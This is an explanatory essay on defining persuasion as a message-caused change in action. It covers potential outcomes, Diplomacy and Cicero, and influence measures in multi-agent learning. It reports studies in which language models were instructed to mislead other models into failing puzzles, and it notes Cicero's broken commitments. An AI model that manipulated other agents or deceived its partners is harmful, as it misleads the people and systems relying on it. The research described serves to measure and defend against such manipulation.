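# Persuasion defined as a change in action caused by a message, and what measuring actions can and cannot show

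## Messages, actions and the comparison between them

Persuasion is influence through communication, in which one party sends a message and another thinks or acts differently because of it. People have written about it since Aristotle, and social scientists have run thousands of experiments on it, but they have not all measured the same thing. Economists mostly study what people do. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2019) describe a literature on how far persuasive effort affects the behaviour of consumers, voters, donors and investors. Communication researchers have mostly studied what people think, and have traditionally focused on attitudes, according to Worthington's *What is Persuasion?*, a chapter of an open textbook. Thought and action often change together, and then it matters little which one is measured, but they can differ even in something as ordinary as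 how a person gets to work.

A commuter normally crosses a river by the bridge, though there is a tunnel a little further on. One morning her passenger looks up from his phone and tells her the bridge is closed.

A man warns a commuter against taking the bridge. A convinced commuter believes him and takes the tunnel. An obliging commuter thinks his news is out of date, but he is fretting and she would rather not argue, so she takes the tunnel too. A decided commuter was already going to take the tunnel because she has a parcel to drop off at the far end. A wavering commuter half believes him, thinks it over, and takes the bridge.

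### The parts of the story

The persuader sends a message and the recipient receives it. Neither has to be a person. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) used language models in both roles. One model had to choose, for example, the best deal from four online listings or the safe patch from four proposed code changes. A second model sent it suggestions, which were helpful in some runs and harmful in others. The action is whatever the recipient does after receiving the message, such as turning a steering wheel, voting, buying something or merging code.

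The passenger never said "take the tunnel", but a request can be implicit. In *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) give the example of a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote. In their account, the recipient must recognise that someone is urging her to respond in a certain way. We write a* for the action that a message urges, which here is taking the tunnel.

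A belief is what the recipient takes to be true. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who believes a thing tends to behave in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true. The convinced commuter wants to get to work and believes the bridge is closed, so she turns off. Beliefs also come in degrees, which can conveniently be written as probabilities.

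In persuasion research, an attitude is how favourably someone judges a thing, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. (Philosophers use the word more broadly and count belief itself as an attitude.) If the commuter rates the tunnel 2 out of 10 because it stinks of exhaust, that rating measures her attitude. It can stay at 2 while her belief about the bridge reverses, and she can still drive through the tunnel even though she hates it.

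Compliance here means doing what a message urges without coming to believe what it claims, as the obliging commuter does. Cialdini and Goldstein use the word more broadly, for any case of going along with a request, which would include the convinced commuter as well. The narrower sense is closer to that of the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) speaks of compliance when someone accepts influence in order to get a favourable reaction from the other party or avoid an unfavourable one.

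Kelman had experimental reasons for distinguishing outward conformity from real acceptance. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953), seventh-graders received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed one group to support the message, offering an attractive, assured reward for doing so, and left another group much freer. The pressed group conformed more in the essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group had changed its attitudes more. The pressure apparently produced written agreement but little change in attitude.

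He later proposed that compliance can be recognized in practice by its dependence on surveillance. To test this, he played college students one of four taped interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation, and varied how the speaker came across. The students' change of opinion depended on the speaker seeing their answers when the speaker appeared to control rewards and punishments, but not when the speaker seemed credible. Similarly, if each commuter were alone in the car and heard the same news on the radio, the convinced one should still take the tunnel, while the obliging one should go back to her bridge.

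### What the tunnel costs

Some numbers will make the four women easier to compare. The tunnel adds 10 minutes to the trip, whatever the state of the bridge. The bridge adds nothing if it is open and 40 minutes if it is closed, since she then has to queue, turn round and come back. Let p be her probability that the bridge is closed. Her expected delay by the bridge is 40p minutes, so if she cares only about time she takes the tunnel when

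40p > 10, that is, when p > 0.25.

Forecasters call this calculation the cost-loss problem. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith compare the cost C of a protective action with the expected loss pL. Protection is worthwhile when the probability p is above C/L, which is 10/40 for the commuter. Economic theorists use the same structure to model persuasion. In the "belief-threshold games" of *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), the receiver keeps to a default action until her probability for some state of the world reaches a threshold, and the sender's payoff depends only on what she does. In the commuter's case, that sender would be a passenger who wants to take the tunnel whether or not the bridge is closed.

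Suppose that all four commuters start the morning with a probability of 0.05 that the bridge is closed.

| Commuter | Probability of closure after the message | Route without the message | Route with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 0.90 | bridge | tunnel |
| Obliging | 0.05 | bridge | tunnel |
| Decided | 0.90 | tunnel | tunnel |
| Wavering | 0.20 | bridge | bridge |

For the convinced commuter, the expected delay by the bridge rises from 2 minutes to 36, so the tunnel, with its 10-minute delay, becomes the better choice. The obliging commuter still expects to lose only 2 minutes on the bridge, but she takes the tunnel and gives up 8 minutes, on average, for a quiet car. The threshold alone does not determine what she does, because she is weighing something besides travel time. The same is true of the decided commuter, because of her parcel.

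"Half believes" was a loose description of the wavering commuter, whose belief rose fourfold but only to 0.20. She still takes the bridge because she expects to lose 8 minutes there, against 10 in the tunnel. At 0.5, she would expect to lose 20 minutes on the bridge and would take the tunnel. Had she started at 0.24, a rise to 0.26 would have been enough to change her route. Whether a change in belief changes the action therefore depends on whether the belief crosses the threshold, not on how large the change is. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a closed bridge delayed her by 60 minutes, the threshold would fall to 10/60, or about 0.17, and the same evidence would lead her to take the tunnel.

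### Two drives, only one of which happens

A camera at the tunnel mouth would film the same action whether the commuter had been convinced, was obliging the passenger or had already decided. To identify the commuter who had already decided, an observer would need to know what that commuter would have done on the same morning, in the same car, if the passenger had kept quiet.

Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Write A(m) for the recipient's action if she gets message m, and A(0) for her action if she doesn't. Both are defined before anyone speaks, and the last two columns of the table list them. The passenger then either speaks or stays silent, so only one of the two actions can be observed. The other is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing, here the message, had been different.

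Nobody can observe how the same unit responds under both conditions, so the effect of a cause on that unit cannot be observed either. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We see her test score at the end of that year, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme. He concedes that some cases feel different, such as flicking a light switch up and down, where we seem to see both outcomes. But this assumes that the room is otherwise the same from one moment to the next, which anyone who had just watched the light flicker for no reason would doubt.

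The commuter is much more like the fourth-grader. Repeating her trip the next day with a silent passenger doesn't help much, because by then she has heard the first day's news and knows how it turned out. Software that can be restarted from a saved state is closer to the light switch, although a program that picks its outputs partly at random can choose differently on two otherwise identical runs.

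Nobody can observe a message's effect on one person, but researchers can estimate its average effect by comparing groups, which Holland calls the statistical solution. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 200 commuters to decide who hears that the bridge is closed, and 100 hear it. If 70 of them take the tunnel and 20 of the other 100 do, then, leaving chance aside, the message raised tunnel use by 50 percentage points.

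The coin flip matters because people otherwise choose for themselves whether to receive a message, as they do in Jun and Lee's example of the effect of watching Fox News on voting Republican. People who already lean Republican may be more likely to watch. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would then mix the channel's effect with differences that already existed between the two groups.

Even when a coin flip decides who hears the message, the average effect doesn't identify the people whose actions it changed. Among the 70 who heard the message and took the tunnel, about 20 would have taken it anyway, but the film doesn't show which 20. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) calls sending a message to such people "preaching to the converted". It sorts recipients into the already-persuaded, the persuadable and the never-persuadable. In the example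 those come to 20, 50 and 30 per hundred, provided that the message drove nobody from the tunnel to the bridge. The labels depend only on actions, so the convinced commuter and the obliging commuter both count as persuadable. Each has A(0) = bridge and A(m) = tunnel, although only one of them believed the message.

The baseline, written A(0), is what the recipient does, or would do, without the message. The notation makes the baseline look more definite than it is, because "no message" can describe several different situations and, as Holland insists, a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. Robinson and colleagues use as their baseline how well a model does its task with no advisor present. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which asks whether persuading an AI agent changes how it goes about a later task, compares the persuasive conversation with a neutral one that has the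 same number of turns. In the commuter example, the first baseline corresponds to a silent passenger and the second to one who chats about football. The chat might itself change what the driver does, for instance by distracting them so that they miss the turning for the bridge.

### The action definition

A message m persuades a recipient to take the urged action a* if she takes a* under m and would not have taken it without m, that is, if A(m) = a* and A(0) ≠ a*. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) applies much the same test to the board game Diplomacy, using the moves a player planned before the talking began as a stand-in for A(0).

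By this definition the passenger persuades the convinced commuter and the obliging one, but not the other two. The older view, which Worthington takes from the communication scholar O'Keefe, requires a change in the recipient's mental state, whether or not any behaviour follows. On that view the passenger still persuades the convinced commuter, but he fails with the obliging one, who turns off without believing him and whose probability never leaves 0.05. He has at least some success with the wavering commuter and changes the decided commuter's mind about the bridge, although both women drive exactly where they would have driven anyway.

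## The view that persuasion is a change in action

Someone who defines persuasion by what recipients do can measure it without knowing what they think. The measurement doesn't depend on whether the obliging commuter secretly doubted her passenger.

Defining persuasion by actions lets researchers measure it without estimating beliefs, as a study of the board game Diplomacy shows. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to measure both persuasion and deception. Deceiving someone means changing what she believes, so a full measure of deception would require an estimate of the victim's beliefs before and after the lie. The researchers left that to future work and instead counted broken commitments, which are moves that a player agreed to make and then didn't. Even these were hard to interpret. In one game, the player running France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then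 moved in. The player may have marked a lie as truthful or may have had a change of mind later, and the orders record only where the army went. The researchers could, however, define persuasion entirely in terms of orders.

Measuring actions also lets researchers compare different recipients. Two people who rate a candidate 6 out of 10 may mean different things, and a game-playing program may have no rating to give. But if a fleet in the game moves to Sweden, researchers can record the same action whether a person or a program ordered it.

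Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, argue that definitions of persuasion based on belief and attitude suit people but carry over badly to language models, because models lack mental states in the human sense. They therefore define persuasion between models by a change of answer. The recipient answers a question, the persuader argues for a different answer, and the recipient answers again. If the recipient first chose A and the persuader argued for D, a second answer of D counts as persuasion. A switch to B, or a refusal, goes into a separate category. This measure does not depend on whether language models have beliefs.

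A simpler argument for this view is that other people are often affected only by the action. A commuter who drives because a message convinced them adds one car to the queue at the tunnel, and so does a commuter who drives only to oblige the sender. If a model merges a harmful code change because another model recommended it, the damage is the same whether it trusted the recommendation or merely gave in.

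### Orders written down before the talking

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power just before the First World War and compete for territory, especially regions called supply centres. They negotiate during each turn and then submit orders for their armies and fleets. Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, plays the game and negotiates in ordinary English.

To score an exchange, write I for the set of orders that the recipient planned before the talking began, F for the set that the recipient finally submitted, and a for the move that the persuader suggested. Then

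persuasion = 1 if a is in F and a is not in I, and 0 otherwise.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured I in the same form for people and for Cicero. They asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. Cicero chooses its moves and then generates messages to fit them, so the researchers logged those moves. These plans are a fair baseline as long as the players would have carried them out without any messages.

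One of their examples is easy to score by hand. England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden first, and offers support there. Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, next to Sweden, so the suggested move a is "fleet, Skagerrak to Sweden". Germany had planned to send that fleet to the North Sea. Suppose it had also planned to move an army from Munich to Burgundy. After the talk, it orders the fleet to Sweden and the army to stay in Munich.

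- I = {fleet Skagerrak to North Sea, army Munich to Burgundy}
- F = {fleet Skagerrak to Sweden, army Munich holds}

The suggested move is in F and not in I, so England scores 1. The army's change of plan makes no difference, because England suggested nothing about the army. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, England would score 0, even if Germany thanked it for the idea. England would also score 0 if the fleet had gone to Denmark, even if England's message had made Germany decide against the North Sea.

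The hard part is getting a move from the message. England never mentioned a fleet or the Skagerrak, so a reader has to infer both from the board. The researchers had people annotate the meaning of 8,878 utterances in a machine-readable notation, then trained software on the annotations to extract the moves. About half of those utterances contained no move, and many others left out the unit or the place.

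They then ran 24 games. People filled 69 of the seats and Cicero filled the other 99, and between them they sent 27,665 messages. For both kinds of player, around 8% of messages were attempts at persuasion. The success rates differed:

| Persuader | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

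Human persuaders did about twice as well as Cicero at persuading humans. Neither did well at persuading Cicero, and the gap between them was small.

The recipients in the top two rows knew in advance that a computer was playing, and they got better at spotting it as a game went on. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of the messages from other people, although by the researchers' rough count Cicero broke its commitments less often than the humans did. Some of Cicero's suggestions may therefore have failed because of who sent them, so the two rows don't compare the writing alone. This is no objection to the definition, since a message that fails through distrust has still failed. But the 10.9% was measured among wary opponents, and might have been different with other recipients.

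The detector also made mistakes, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72 on a sample of about 4,800 messages. For every 100 exchanges it flagged as persuasion, about 81 were correct, and it missed roughly 30 others. It checked back only as far as the previous message, so it could miss a player who gave way gradually over a ten-minute conversation. If people did more of their persuading gradually than Cicero did, the real gap was wider than the table shows.

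These results concern a program from 2022. By February 2026, Robinson and colleagues summarised research on newer language models as finding them typically at least as persuasive as people. But the Cicero results still show that winning is not proof of persuasiveness, since Cicero won 20 of the 24 games while being the less persuasive kind of player. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send either full English, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

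### Puzzles solved alone and failed with advice

Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated their success rates as a share of all attempts. An attempt to persuade someone to make a move she has already planned can never count as a success, so including such attempts lowers the rate. Robinson and colleagues left those cases out to avoid this. All the experiments in the February 2026 version of their study used the puzzle game Sokoban.

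In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every goal square has a box on it. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Robinson and colleagues had five language models play ten such puzzles, first alone and then with advice from another model. They allowed twice as many moves as the shortest solution needed. The advisor got the solution from a planning program, so that a poor puzzle-solver could still be a good advisor. The researchers told some advisors to help and others to make the player fail, either by wasting its moves or by getting a box stuck.

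Let ω be the outcome that the advisor is aiming at, with 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for a failed one. Write z(A) for the outcome when player A works alone and z(A|B) for the outcome when B advises. The advisor scores

1 if z(A|B) = ω and z(A) ≠ ω, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a player can't solve a certain puzzle. A malicious advisor comes along and the player fails again. The advisor got what it wanted, but the player was heading there anyway, like the decided commuter with her parcel, and nobody can tell whether the advice did anything. The advisor scores 0, and the case also drops out of the denominator:

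persuasion rate = (cases scoring 1) / (cases where z(A) ≠ ω).

Suppose a player solves eight of ten puzzles alone, but only three of those eight with a malicious advisor. The advisor's rate is 5/8 rather than 5/10, because it includes only the puzzles the player solved alone. Economists use a ratio of the same form for votes and purchases.

The formula looks like the action definition, but a* was the action that the message urges, whereas ω is the outcome that the advisor aims for. The two can differ in Sokoban. One malicious advisor, aiming to make the player fail, recommended pushing the red box up against the top wall, supposedly to make room near a goal. A player that ignored this advice but ran out of moves through its own mistakes would count as persuaded, while one that followed a wasteful suggestion but still finished in time would not. The Diplomacy rule instead scores the suggested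 action. The outcome may well be the better thing to score in a study of harm, but then a high rate doesn't show that players followed the advice.

The main results, for players that had no warning about malicious advisors except in the last column, were these:

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion rate, helpful advisor | Persuasion rate, malicious advisor | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
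|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.580 | 0.880 | 0.591 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.780 | 0.840 | 0.614 | 0.029 | 0.629 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.280 | 0.520 | 0.432 | −0.070 | −0.056 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.980 | 0.800 | 0.545 | −0.418 | −0.055 |

GPT-5 was the most effective malicious advisor, with a success rate of 0.727. That rate is consistent with 32 successes in 44 usable cases, and the other four malicious rates also fit whole numbers out of 44. If all five rates are out of 44, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 27 successes, five fewer than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 19. But Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave good hints when instructed to mislead, so its low rate may partly reflect how seldom it tried to mislead.

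Vigilance applies the same comparison to the recipient. A player gains a point if it solves a puzzle despite malicious advice, or if good advice helps it solve one that it fails alone. It loses a point if it fails a puzzle despite good advice, or if it receives malicious advice and fails one that it solves alone. Other cases don't count, and the average score ranges from −1 to 1. A player can't do well simply by ignoring all advice, because it loses a point whenever it fails a puzzle that good advice would have helped it solve.

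Grok 4 Fast solved 98% of the puzzles alone, but its vigilance score against malicious advisors was −0.520, which is what 12 solved puzzles and 38 failures would give. GPT-5's score of 0.760 is consistent with 44 solved and 6 failed. Being able to solve a puzzle evidently didn't protect a player from bad advice about it. Warning the players that advice might be manipulative helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal and DeepSeek R1 hardly at all. These models are from 2025, and the ranking may not hold for later ones, but researchers can use such scores to tell a gullible player from an incapable one without asking players what they thought of their advisors.

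### Listening as a shift in probabilities

Both rules give a yes or a no for each case. Researchers who build artificial agents can be more exact, because they can often read off the probability that an agent will take each action. Some of them study emergent communication, in which agents start with meaningless symbols and may learn to use them to cooperate. To find out whether communication has emerged, these researchers need to know whether agents respond to the messages they receive.

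Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour. Write π(o, m) for the agent's behaviour when it observes o and receives message m, and π(o, 0) for its behaviour with a blank in place of the message. Positive listening means that, for some m,

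‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where the bars stand for a distance between the courses of action that can be expected in the two cases. This is the comparison of A(0) with A(m) again, with probabilities in place of single actions. It also gets round much of Holland's problem, because a researcher can give a program the same observation with two different messages and read off both sets of probabilities.

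To say how much an agent listens, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. Let p(m) be the probability that the persuader sends message m, and p(a|m) the probability that the recipient takes action a when the researcher sets the message to m. Averaging over messages gives p(a), the recipient's overall probability of taking a. In a single situation, the measure is

Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|m) log [p(a|m) / p(a)],

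and the researchers average it over many test games. The quantity is a mutual information, meaning the amount that knowing the message tells an observer about the action. It is zero if the recipient behaves the same way whatever the message.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put nearly the same quantity to a different use. They paid agents for it. For the message m that an agent actually sent, its influence reward with respect to one recipient is

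c(m) = Σₐ p(a|m) log [p(a|m) / p(a)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The total reward is the sum of c over all the other agents. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average of c is the mutual information, so in a single situation Lowe and colleagues' formula is the average of c(m) over the messages the persuader might send.

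Suppose the commuter's car drives itself. It takes the tunnel with probability 0.7 if the passenger says the bridge is closed and with probability 0.2 if he says nothing, and he speaks on half of all mornings. Its overall probability of taking the tunnel is then 0.45. Using natural logarithms,

c(warning) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.55) ≈ 0.127

c(silence) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.45) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.55) ≈ 0.138

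and the average of the two is about 0.133. If the car always took the tunnel after a warning and never otherwise, all three figures would be log 2, or about 0.693.

The passenger scores slightly higher for saying nothing than for speaking, which is odd if the number is supposed to measure persuasion. This happens because the formula treats silence as one more message, and silence moves the car a little further from its average behaviour than the warning does. The formula also contains no a*. If the car did the opposite, taking the tunnel with probability 0.2 after a warning and 0.7 after silence, the average influence would still be 0.133, even though this would be backlash, where a message drives the recipient away from the action it urges. The action definition separates the two cases, counting the first as a gain of 50 percentage points in tunnel use and the second as a loss of 50. Influence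 in this sense is therefore broader than persuasion, and a researcher who finds it still has to check whether the message moved the recipient toward the urged action or away from it.

### Agents that signalled to nobody

Lowe and colleagues had a practical reason for insisting on listening. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which a new table each round gave each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. The agents could exchange symbols before acting. After training, an agent's symbols gave information about its next move, and by the usual measures the two seemed to be communicating.

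When the researchers changed the symbols, however, very little happened. In games with two actions each, the message made practically no difference to the recipient in about 89% of rounds, and with eight actions each, in 99.9%. The average influence score in the two-action games was 1.408, against 1.386 for a recipient that ignores messages completely. (In their published figures a deaf recipient scores the logarithm of the number of symbols, not the zero that the formula above gives.)

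They then trained fresh pairs and scrambled the channel, so that each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's. The symbols an agent sent could no longer help either agent, but they still predicted the sender's moves just as well. This happened because a single network produced both the move and the symbol. Its inner layers sorted situations by the move the agent was about to make, and the symbols reflected that sorting as a side effect. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for its symbols, most of the relationship disappeared. The recipients had little reason to use the symbols in any case, since both agents could see the payoff tables and the symbols added almost nothing to them.

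Changing the message while leaving the channel in place avoids two problems with removing the channel to see whether the agents do worse. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may have helped the agents learn even if the channel never carried a message. Lowe and colleagues add that networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so an agent may do worse when the symbols are suddenly blanked out, even if it never used them.

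Observing which actions follow which messages can also hide a message's influence. Suppose a persuader always announces its next move truthfully, and the recipient always picks the best reply, which depends on payoffs that change every round. Over many rounds, the recipient will take each action about half the time after either announcement. A researcher who pools the rounds will therefore find no connection between announcements and actions, even though the recipient uses the announcement to choose every reply. For this reason, the causal influence measure uses separate probabilities for each situation and averages across situations only afterwards.

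### Influence without a message

Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a reward of αe + βc, where e is what the agent earns in the game, c is its influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights. They used two games in which agents collect apples and the group does better if its members show some restraint. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans the river.

The simplest version of the influence reward counted influence through any action, and the results show why a definition of persuasion has to mention messages. In a small test environment, one agent was shut in a box while another could either open the box or keep eating apples. Without the influence reward, the free agent never opened the box. With it, the agent opened the box in 88% of runs, and its influence reward jumped when it did. Opening the box changed the trapped agent's behaviour without persuading it of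 anything.

Cleanup produced a harder case, in which one agent with the influence reward began moving only when it was going after an apple. Another agent that saw it move could infer that an apple was ahead, even one outside its own field of view, and change course. The first agent's movement had become a kind of message, although the researchers had provided no symbols for it.

In a later experiment, the agents did have symbols to communicate with, and the influence reward applied only to those symbols. These agents learned faster than agents without the reward, and for most of the training they collected more apples as a group. In Cleanup, the best results came with α set to 0 for the part of the network that chose the symbols, which means that part learned to communicate only from the reward for affecting what others did next.

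Jaques and colleagues argue that the recipient's position prevents such agents from becoming manipulators. The recipient is free to ignore the symbols and is rewarded only for apples, so it should respond only when doing so helps it collect more. They found that agents that were influenced more also tended to collect more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data came from 100 different training set-ups, and a set-up that makes agents more competent in general might improve both how they respond to messages and how well they forage. Jaques and colleagues also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so an unreliable persuader would lose its influence over time. This constraint doesn't apply to a stranger who has only one chance to speak.

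### Signals defined by what they do to the receiver

Biologists have long defined animal signals by their effects. In "Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?" (1978), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs treated communication as a way for one animal to change another's behaviour to its own advantage, and doubted that it should be described as sharing information. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved.

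The conditions about evolution exclude many things that change another animal's behaviour. A mosquito finds a sleeping person by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but breathing didn't evolve to attract mosquitoes, so breath isn't a signal. A stag that shoves a rival backwards changes the rival's behaviour, but unlike a roar that makes the rival retreat, the shove doesn't depend on an evolved response. In the experiment by Jaques and colleagues, opening the box resembles the shove. The agent that walked only towards apples is closer to the roar if training stands in for evolution, since the influence reward favoured this habit for its effect on others. Jaques and colleagues compare the habit to the waggle dance of honeybees.

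These conditions also make the biologists' definition less strict about single cases than the action definition of persuasion. A roar is still a signal when a deaf stag ignores it, because roars have worked in the past. The action definition doesn't count a message as persuasion if it leaves its recipient's action unchanged, even if the same words have often worked on others.

A common objection to defining signals by effect is that it leaves out information. A honeybee's dance indicates where food is. Suppose two bees follow the dance equally closely, but one flies to the flowers and the other stays in the hive. The second bee may have learned as much as the first, but her behaviour doesn't show it. Information also seems necessary to explain why the signal works. If the dances had nothing to do with food, bees that ignored them would waste less effort, and over many generations the response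 should fade. Jaques and colleagues use the same reasoning when they argue that a free listener will respond only to useful symbols.

A defender of the effect-based definition can accept all this. Information may explain why receivers generally respond to signals without being part of what makes something a signal. Symbols can also carry a lot of information and have almost no effect on receivers, as those sent by Lowe and colleagues' agents did.

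Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues found that when persuaders sent this reasoning along with their argument, the persuasion rate rose from 46.3% to 65.8%. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length. The rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding, 61.6% with random text, and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated over and over, which was higher than with the real reasoning. On the action view, the filler made the messages more persuasive, and this is a finding about the recipients. Someone who thinks that persuading means giving reasons will say that most of the extra successes weren't persuasion. But content still affected the recipients. When the researchers substituted another model's reasoning about the same question, the rate dropped to 32.4%, below the 46.3% that persuaders achieved with no reasoning attached.

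## The view that persuasion is a change of mind

A passenger can persuade a commuter that the bridge is closed, and can also persuade her to take the tunnel. Defining persuasion as a change in action covers only the second. A history book may persuade a reader that lead pipes had little to do with the fall of Rome without changing anything in particular that she does.

Someone who defines persuasion as a change of mind can cover both persuading a person that something is true and persuading a person to act. In one of Worthington's examples, a student persuades Alex that adding a minor in communication would help his career. In another, the student persuades him to add it. Worthington takes the second example to imply that Alex changed his opinion of the minor before he enrolled in it. On this view, persuading someone to act means changing their mind, which results in the action.

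A change of mind also affects more actions than the one a researcher records. The convinced commuter will come home through the tunnel and call her husband, who drives the same way an hour later, to tell him to avoid the bridge. The obliging commuter took the same tunnel, but if her husband asks, she will tell him the bridge is fine. A defender of the action view could add the phone call and the trip home to the actions being compared, but the list has no natural end, and its items have little in common except that someone who believed the bridge was closed would do them. Naming the belief is shorter, and it lets us predict actions that nobody thought to list.

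### O'Keefe's standard case

O'Keefe, on whom Worthington relies, thinks strict definitions of persuasion always run into objections. He prefers to describe the features of cases that nearly everyone accepts. (Worthington compares the word "condiment", which plainly covers ketchup, plainly doesn't cover a burger bun, and may or may not cover hummus.)

In a standard case of persuasion, the persuader succeeds, so someone who failed can say "I tried to persuade her" but not "I persuaded her." The persuader also means to succeed, which is why we have to add "accidentally" when the effect was unintended. The persuader works through communication, so talking a roommate into going downstairs to clean the kitchen counts, but pushing her down there doesn't. The recipient keeps some freedom, and her mental state changes, as the mind view requires.

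McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, works with O'Keefe's account and adds that persuasion has a direction. If the passenger argues so badly that the driver becomes surer that the bridge is open, he has changed her mind but hasn't persuaded her. McKenna also points out that attitudes rest on feelings and past behaviour as well as beliefs. A passenger who vividly describes the tunnel's exhaust fumes may lower a driver's rating of the tunnel without telling her anything she didn't know.

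Other definitions give behaviour a larger place. LibreTexts' *Persuasion, Defined* collects several, including Richard Perloff's, in which communicators try to change "attitudes or behavior". Lumen Learning's *Persuasion* defines it as an attempt to get someone to behave in a way, or adopt a point of view, that she otherwise would not have. This definition applies the counterfactual comparison to points of view as well as behaviour, so the comparison is not unique to the action view. If b(m) is the recipient's belief after message m and b(0) is her belief without it, the mind view can compare the beliefs b(m) and b(0) just as the action view compares the actions A(m) and A(0).

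The communication scholar Gerald Miller, in "On Being Persuaded" (1980), divided persuasion into shaping, reinforcing and changing responses. A message shapes a response when the recipient had none before, as when a colleague tells a newcomer to the city which way to drive to work. It reinforces a response the recipient already makes, and it changes a response when the recipient used to do or think something else. The convinced commuter is a case of change. The action view can also account for shaping, since the newcomer would have taken some route without the advice. Reinforcement is harder for the action view to account for, because by definition the recipient does the same thing as before.

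Reinforcing a belief can affect later actions even if it doesn't change the immediate one. Suppose a driver already thinks the bridge is closed with probability 0.6, and she prefers the tunnel whenever that probability is above 0.25. The passenger's news raises it to 0.95, but she would have taken the tunnel anyway. Then a friend calls to say the bridge looked open, which divides the odds of closure by six. Her probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.76, and she stays with the tunnel. Without the passenger's news, it would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, and she would have gone back to the bridge. A researcher who stopped observing before the call would have recorded no effect, even though the passenger's message had already changed how she would respond to the next one.

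### An act named after its effect

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what people do in speaking from what they bring about by speaking. A man who says "Shoot her!" urges or orders his hearer to shoot, which Austin calls an illocutionary act. If the hearer is moved to do it, the man has also persuaded him to shoot. Austin calls this a perlocutionary act because it consists in having an effect. He likewise treats arguing as illocutionary and convincing as perlocutionary. Someone who heard a recording of the conversation in the commuter's car could tell that the passenger had warned her, but not whether he had persuaded her.

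A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that the bridge is closed," but cannot convince someone just by saying "I convince you that the bridge is closed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses this difference as a first test for telling speech acts such as promising from acts such as convincing.

Both views of persuasion can therefore cite Austin. He requires an effect, but it can be on the audience's "feelings, thoughts, or actions", and his examples include both "he convinced me that" and "he persuaded me to". He also allows unintended effects, such as stopping someone from doing something by innocently telling him what would happen if he did.

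O'Keefe's standard case excludes such accidents, and an open textbook chapter called *Persuasion* gives a reason to exclude them. In its example, a student walks through a lounge, sees someone asleep on a couch, and decides to take a nap. If this counts as persuasion, almost anything can persuade anyone. The action definition already excludes this case because it requires an urged action a*, and the sleeper urges nothing. The definition could also require the persuader to intend a*, but an observer would then need some evidence about the persuader's mind, even if not about the recipient's.

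### Threats, bribes and orders

Austin says that one may persuade someone "by gently swinging a big stick". Many people would call this a threat, not persuasion. On its own, the action definition can't distinguish the two, since a threat that works makes the recipient do something she would not otherwise have done.

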